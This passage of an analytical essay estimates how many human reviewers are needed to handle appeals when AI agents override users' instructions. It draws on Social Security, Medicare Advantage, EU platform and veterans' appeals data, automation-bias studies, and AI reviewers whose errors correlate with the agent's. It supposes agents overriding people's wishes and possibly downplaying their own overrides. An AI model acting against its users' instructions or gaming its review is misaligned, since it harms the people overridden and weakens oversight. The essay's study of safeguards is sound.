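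backlog = starting backlog + (arrivals per month − capacity per month) × *t*

As long as arrivals exceed capacity, the backlog keeps growing. After a year, 24,000 people would be waiting, and a new appeal would take nearly four days to reach the front of the queue. If the woman in the savings example appealed on Tuesday, she would miss Friday's deadline because the company was 1% short of staff. In practice, the queue would grow more slowly as people gave up, but those people would still have no decision.

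A company also needs spare capacity for surges in appeals. Suppose a faulty update doubles appeals for one week, adding about 46,000 cases. A company with 5% more capacity than it normally needs can clear 10,000 extra cases a month, so it would need more than four months to catch up.

Social Security disability appeals in the United States show the same pattern. People refused benefits can eventually ask for a hearing before a judge. The Social Security Administration's *Caseload Analysis Report* (2026) shows that 278,526 cases were waiting at the start of October 2025. Requests outnumbered decisions in each of the next nine months, and 362,657 cases were waiting by the end of June. The number of judges on duty fell from 990 in October to 922 in July.

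The backlog levelled off in July, when 41,787 requests arrived and judges and senior attorneys together decided 42,148 cases. By then, each available judge was deciding 2.06 cases per working day, up from 1.56 in October, and fewer requests were arriving per day. But keeping pace with new requests did not clear the cases already waiting. About 358,000 hearings were pending in September, compared with 281,000 a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000* (2026).

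These hearings take far more work than the 20 minutes assumed above. According to the Social Security Administration's *FY27 President's Budget Overview*, the hearings operation completed 83 cases per full-time year of staff work in the 2025 financial year, or one for every 25 paid hours. The average case took 285 days. The agency's 2026 budget comes to about $5,400 per hearing, so such a hearing over a 6,000-euro payment would cost almost as much as the payment.

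### Why few appeals do not mean few mistakes

Social media companies already process appeals in very large numbers. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that EU users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves in about two years, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. At 20 minutes each, these roughly 7 million appeals a month would occupy about 15,000 full-time reviewers, though the platforms may well spend much less time on each one.

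Medicare Advantage gives a better idea of how many people never appeal. These private health plans, an alternative to the US government's insurance for older and disabled people, require advance approval for many treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of the refusals, but insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

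About 3.6 million refusals therefore went unchallenged. Some were surely wrong, but probably fewer than 80.7%, since people choose which refusals to appeal. KFF also notes that a reversal may only mean that the original request lacked the right documents. The same could happen with overrides. If a reviewer releases the payment after learning about the woman's promise to her mother, the agent may have reasoned correctly from what it knew, though it could have learned of the promise by asking her.

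A 2% appeal rate doesn't show that 98% of customers accept a company's overrides, though the company might present it that way. Suppose only people whose wishes were wrongly overridden appeal. The appeal rate is 2% if 10% of overrides are wrong and one in five of the people affected appeals, but it is also 2% if 80% are wrong and one in 40 appeals.

Appeal rates also vary widely between insurers. People appealed 1.6% of refusals at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser's refusals may have been sounder, since it reversed 51.0% of appealed refusals, the lowest share among the large insurers. But Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may also be less willing to challenge it.

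Insurers may review their own decisions more carefully if somebody else will check them. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers the largest insurers in 2025. They reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. (The 67% does not show a fall from 80.7%, because the two analyses cover different insurers and weight them differently.)

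In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically reviews every refusal that the insurer upholds on appeal. The other two markets have no such automatic review. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this may explain the difference, though the markets differ in other ways. A company whose agents override people could likewise be required to send every hold it upheld to an outside body. That would take more reviewers, but the company's own staff would have less reason to approve holds without reading the file.

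The table shows how the staffing estimate changes with figures from these systems, and with a much quicker review.

| Assumption changed | Reviewers if agents override 1% of users monthly | Reviewers if agents override everyone weekly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 440 | 193,000 |
| People appeal 11.5% of overrides, as in Medicare Advantage | 2,600 | 1.1 million |
| Each appeal takes 25 hours, as in Social Security hearings | 33,000 | 14 million |
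| Each appeal takes 5 minutes | 110 | 48,000 |

The five minutes allowed in the last row is barely enough time to read an override record, let alone telephone the customer, but that row will appeal most to a company trying to control its costs.

### Whether reviewers notice the errors

People who check a machine's output often defer to it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite having information that shows it is wrong. California's definition of human involvement is meant to prevent this by requiring reviewers to analyse other relevant information as well as the output, but the requirement cannot guarantee that they will.

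*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises some of the older evidence. In a 1999 aviation experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people cross-checked less when an automated aid was present. In 2019, Green and Chen gave participants files about defendants awaiting trial, some of which included an algorithm's risk score. In some conditions, the score widened the racial disparity in participants' decisions. A 2020 study found that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

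Ben Green argued from this kind of evidence that many laws relied on a safeguard that did not work. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 40 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green found that people generally could not do what these policies expected of them, and that the promise of oversight could make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. He proposed that agencies show evidence that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. More recently, he told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases and tight schedules, according to the Ford School (2025), where he teaches.

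Green's critique predates current AI models, but people in newer experiments still follow wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets did in 3.9%.

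Training or experience may have protected the cadets, but it did not make them similarly willing to accept correct advice. This is a problem for a company training its reviewers, because if they learn only to distrust the forecast, they will reverse good overrides as well as bad ones. For most overrides this is the better mistake, because the person gets what she asked for. It is more serious if a gambler has asked for restraint.

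The error rates may be low partly because participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Reviewers could likewise read the woman's instruction and her reasons, then write down a provisional decision before seeing the 80% forecast. However, the experiment's measure of automation bias counted only the errors people made by following wrong advice, so it did not show whether they noticed something the AI had left out. The savings agent's worst mistake was failing to estimate whether she would regret leaving the rent unpaid.

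People may not catch an AI's mistakes even when they know it makes them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people who judged answers with access to an AI that was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", which is very close to a reviewer's position. The researchers concluded that it is difficult to give such people meaningful help.

Reviewers of value forecasts are also hard to test because often nobody knows the right answer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, avoids this problem by testing only whether a different score leads to a different decision about the same applicant. A company could test its reviewers the same way. In the savings example, 13 of 20 comparable models would have held the payment. The company could show some reviewers a forecast from one of the 13 and others a forecast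 from one of the other seven, and keep the rest of the file the same. A forecast is evidence, so it should have some influence. But if reviewers nearly always did what the forecast implied, the outcome of the woman's appeal would depend on which model the company used.

These results may not carry over exactly to a real appeals desk. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks in controlled conditions. A real reviewer can telephone the customer, which should help, but may also have 20 more appeals to decide that day, which would probably make careful review harder.

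### What quality checks did for veterans' appeals

Agencies that decide huge numbers of appeals have tried to protect quality by checking samples of their own decisions. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, examines how well this works. It starts from the assumption in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that agencies would decide more accurately if people had the rights they would have in court. US federal agencies now decide more cases than all the regular federal courts combined, but have struggled to decide them accurately enough. Officials at the three agencies in the study describe a trade-off between quantity and quality.

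The best evidence comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over veterans' benefits. For nearly 15 years, a team of full-time lawyers reviewed a random 5 to 10% of the Board's judges' draft decisions. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The programme was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that a higher court reversed.

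Drafts were selected for review at random, so those the lawyers checked should have been no easier or harder than the rest. *Quality review of mass adjudication* used this natural experiment to compare outcomes across nearly 600,000 cases. The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court reversed the Board. It let judges fix individual errors and gave the Board an accuracy figure, but it did not noticeably improve decisions by the measure it was meant to improve.

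The accuracy figure was misleading too. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, reports that the Board decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018, an increase of 62%. The Board still reported 94% accuracy for 2018, which the researchers found was inaccurate. Ames, who had worked at the Board, told Medical Xpress (2019) that talented lawyers had been producing an "essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems".

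One likely reason is that the programme's two purposes, reporting the organisation's accuracy and correcting its errors, conflicted. An office looks better when it reports few errors, but it has to find as many as it can in order to correct them. An AI company would face the same conflict if one team decided what counted as an error in its AI's overrides and also published the error rate.

Other agencies are also under pressure to decide faster. Social Security plans to go from 83 hearings per full-time year of work to 121 by the 2027 fiscal year, partly by using software that helps draft decisions. Better scheduling and drafting tools could save time without harming anyone. But the veterans' figures show that a steady accuracy rate would be poor evidence that decisions were still as good after the increase.

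The Board still checks a random sample of drafts every month. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the Board had not fully assessed why its most common errors occurred and recommended that it do so. For overrides, assessing causes would mean tracing a wrong savings balance to the faulty bank connection that produced it.

Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) similarly argue that due process in civil courts must cover how institutions secure accurate decisions at scale, as well as the opportunities open to people able to use them. This matters for overrides because a company could give excellent hearings to the 2% who appeal while its agents kept making the same mistakes about everyone else.

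### Urgent cases first

If reviewers cannot decide every appeal at once, they can start with those in which delay would do the most harm. US health insurers already have separate deadlines for standard and urgent requests from doctors to approve treatment. In 2025, Medicare Advantage insurers had 14 days to answer a standard request, but only 72 hours if the longer wait could seriously endanger a patient's life, health or recovery. KFF found that the median response time was about a day for standard requests and less than half a day for urgent ones.

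The company could sort appeals against overrides by the person's deadline and by whether the harm can be undone. The agent should not do the sorting, since it might rate its own overrides as unimportant. The deadline in the override record would usually be enough to sort by. People could also mark their appeals as urgent, and the company could check a sample for exaggeration.

Sorting appeals by urgency protects urgent cases but leaves less reviewer time for the rest. Suppose the company has only 100 reviewers, who can decide 45,000 of the 200,000 appeals each month. If 10,000 are urgent, reviewers can decide all of those quickly. They can then decide only 35,000 of the other 190,000, and most of the remainder will never be reviewed.

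An automatic release would prevent this. If nobody had decided an appeal within 24 hours, or by the person's own deadline if that came sooner, the agent would carry out the original instruction. The queue could then never hold much more than a day's appeals. If the company hired too few reviewers, it would lose the overrides it could not defend in time. The automatic release would need exceptions for cases such as a suspected scam or a person who may lack capacity, and reviewers should decide those first.

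### Random audits and test cases

Audits need surprisingly few people, because the size of the sample depends on how precise the answer must be and hardly at all on the number of overrides. The sample needed for 95% confidence is roughly:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *e*²

Here *p* is the share of overrides that are wrong and *e* is the margin of error. If the auditor assumes that *p* is 0.5, the value that requires the largest sample, and wants a margin of three percentage points, the sample is about 1,070 cases. That is enough whether the agents made 10 million overrides or 4 billion. If each case takes two hours, because the auditor has to talk to the customer, 14 people can finish in a month. Measuring the error rate separately for 50 groups of customers in the same time would take about 710 people.

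An audit of 1,070 overrides will show a company how often its agents are wrong, but it will correct at most those 1,070 decisions. Everyone else benefits only if the company then fixes the problems the auditor found, and the veterans' programme fell short at that step.

Precedents could also save reviewers' time, because one ruling can settle the same question in thousands of appeals. If precedents settled 30% of appeals, the larger company would need about 135,000 reviewers instead of 193,000. Reviewers would still have to consider individually the appeals that depended on personal circumstances, such as a promise to a mother or a dying father in Lisbon.

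Grouping cases becomes unfair when people lose because of a case they had no part in. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) describes a system for handling many consumer claims in private arbitration. Decisions in three representative cases became precedent for all the remaining claimants, who had received no notice of those cases and could not take part. The system also denied claimants access to the other side's evidence and gave the two sides unequal rights of appeal. A court held that these features together were unconscionable under California law. The earlier rule on precedents would avoid the problem of binding absent claimants, since a ruling in the company's favour would not bind other customers.

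### AI reviewers and shared errors

AI reviewers could remove the capacity problem, since a company can run as many as it will pay for. But they would not protect people if they made the same mistakes as the agent.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 overrides, 100 of them wrong, and two AI reviewers each judge all 1,000. Both reviewers are 90% accurate, so each makes 100 mistakes. The first reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. The second reviewer was trained on data similar to the agent's and also lacks information about family promises, so it usually makes mistakes in the same cases as the agent.

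| | Reviewer with independent errors | Reviewer with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong overrides it catches | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Correct overrides it wrongly reverses | 90 of 900 | 30 of 900 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement with the agent | 82% | 94% |

The second reviewer catches only a third as many wrong overrides as the first, but a company that measured only accuracy would see no difference. A company that measured agreement with the agent would choose the second reviewer, because that reviewer would seem more consistent. To tell the two apart, the company has to test them on overrides it already knows were wrong, ideally ones found by auditors who spoke to the customers.

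Human reviewers can make the same errors as the agent. If they read only the company's record, they will not learn about the promise either, and automation bias makes them more likely to accept the agent's conclusion. Their main advantage is that they can ask questions, though an AI reviewer could also be built to do that.

AI reviewers are safest if they can only release payments and must pass any appeal they don't grant to a person. If the AI granted 30% of appeals, as platforms do in the EU, the larger company would still need 135,000 human reviewers. If it granted 80.7%, as Medicare Advantage insurers did in 2024, the company would need about 37,000. The AI would sometimes release a payment that the customer later regretted, but only one she had asked for.

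This arrangement can still fail gradually. If the AI grants the easy appeals, the ones that reach people will be harder and take longer than 20 minutes on average. Reviewers will also see only cases in which an AI has already sided with the agent, which could make them more likely to do the same. The company could reduce this effect by mixing in some appeals that the AI would have granted, without telling reviewers which ones they are.

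### Fewer overrides

The number of reviewers a company needs is proportional to the number of overrides its agents make, so the simplest solution is to make fewer. Suppose the agents ask before acting, and nine times out of ten the person answers and the agent does as she says. The larger company would then need about 19,000 reviewers instead of 193,000, and most people would never have to appeal. The company would probably lose little by having its agents ask, because a forecaster that is right 90% of the time can still be wrong in most of its overrides, as the earlier base-rate example showed.

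A company can use the results of appeals to decide which overrides to give up. Some US health insurers have "gold card" programmes, which exempt doctors from asking for approval if their past requests nearly always met the insurer's rules. KFF reports that the US government is introducing a similar exemption for Medicare's medical equipment suppliers, for example those with at least 90% of their requests approved. An agent could follow the same principle. If reviewers release most of the gifts to relatives that the agent holds, it should stop holding them, and a customer who has won several appeals should not have to keep appealing.

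A regulator could also cap a company's overrides based on how many appeals its reviewers can decide. A company with 440 reviewers can decide 198,000 appeals a month, which is enough for 9.9 million overrides if people appeal 2% of them, but only 1.7 million if they appeal 11.5%. The cap would force a company to hire more reviewers before it let its agents override more people. It would also give the company a new reason to discourage appeals, so the regulator should set the cap using both the share of overrides that people appeal and the share that independent auditors find to be wrong.
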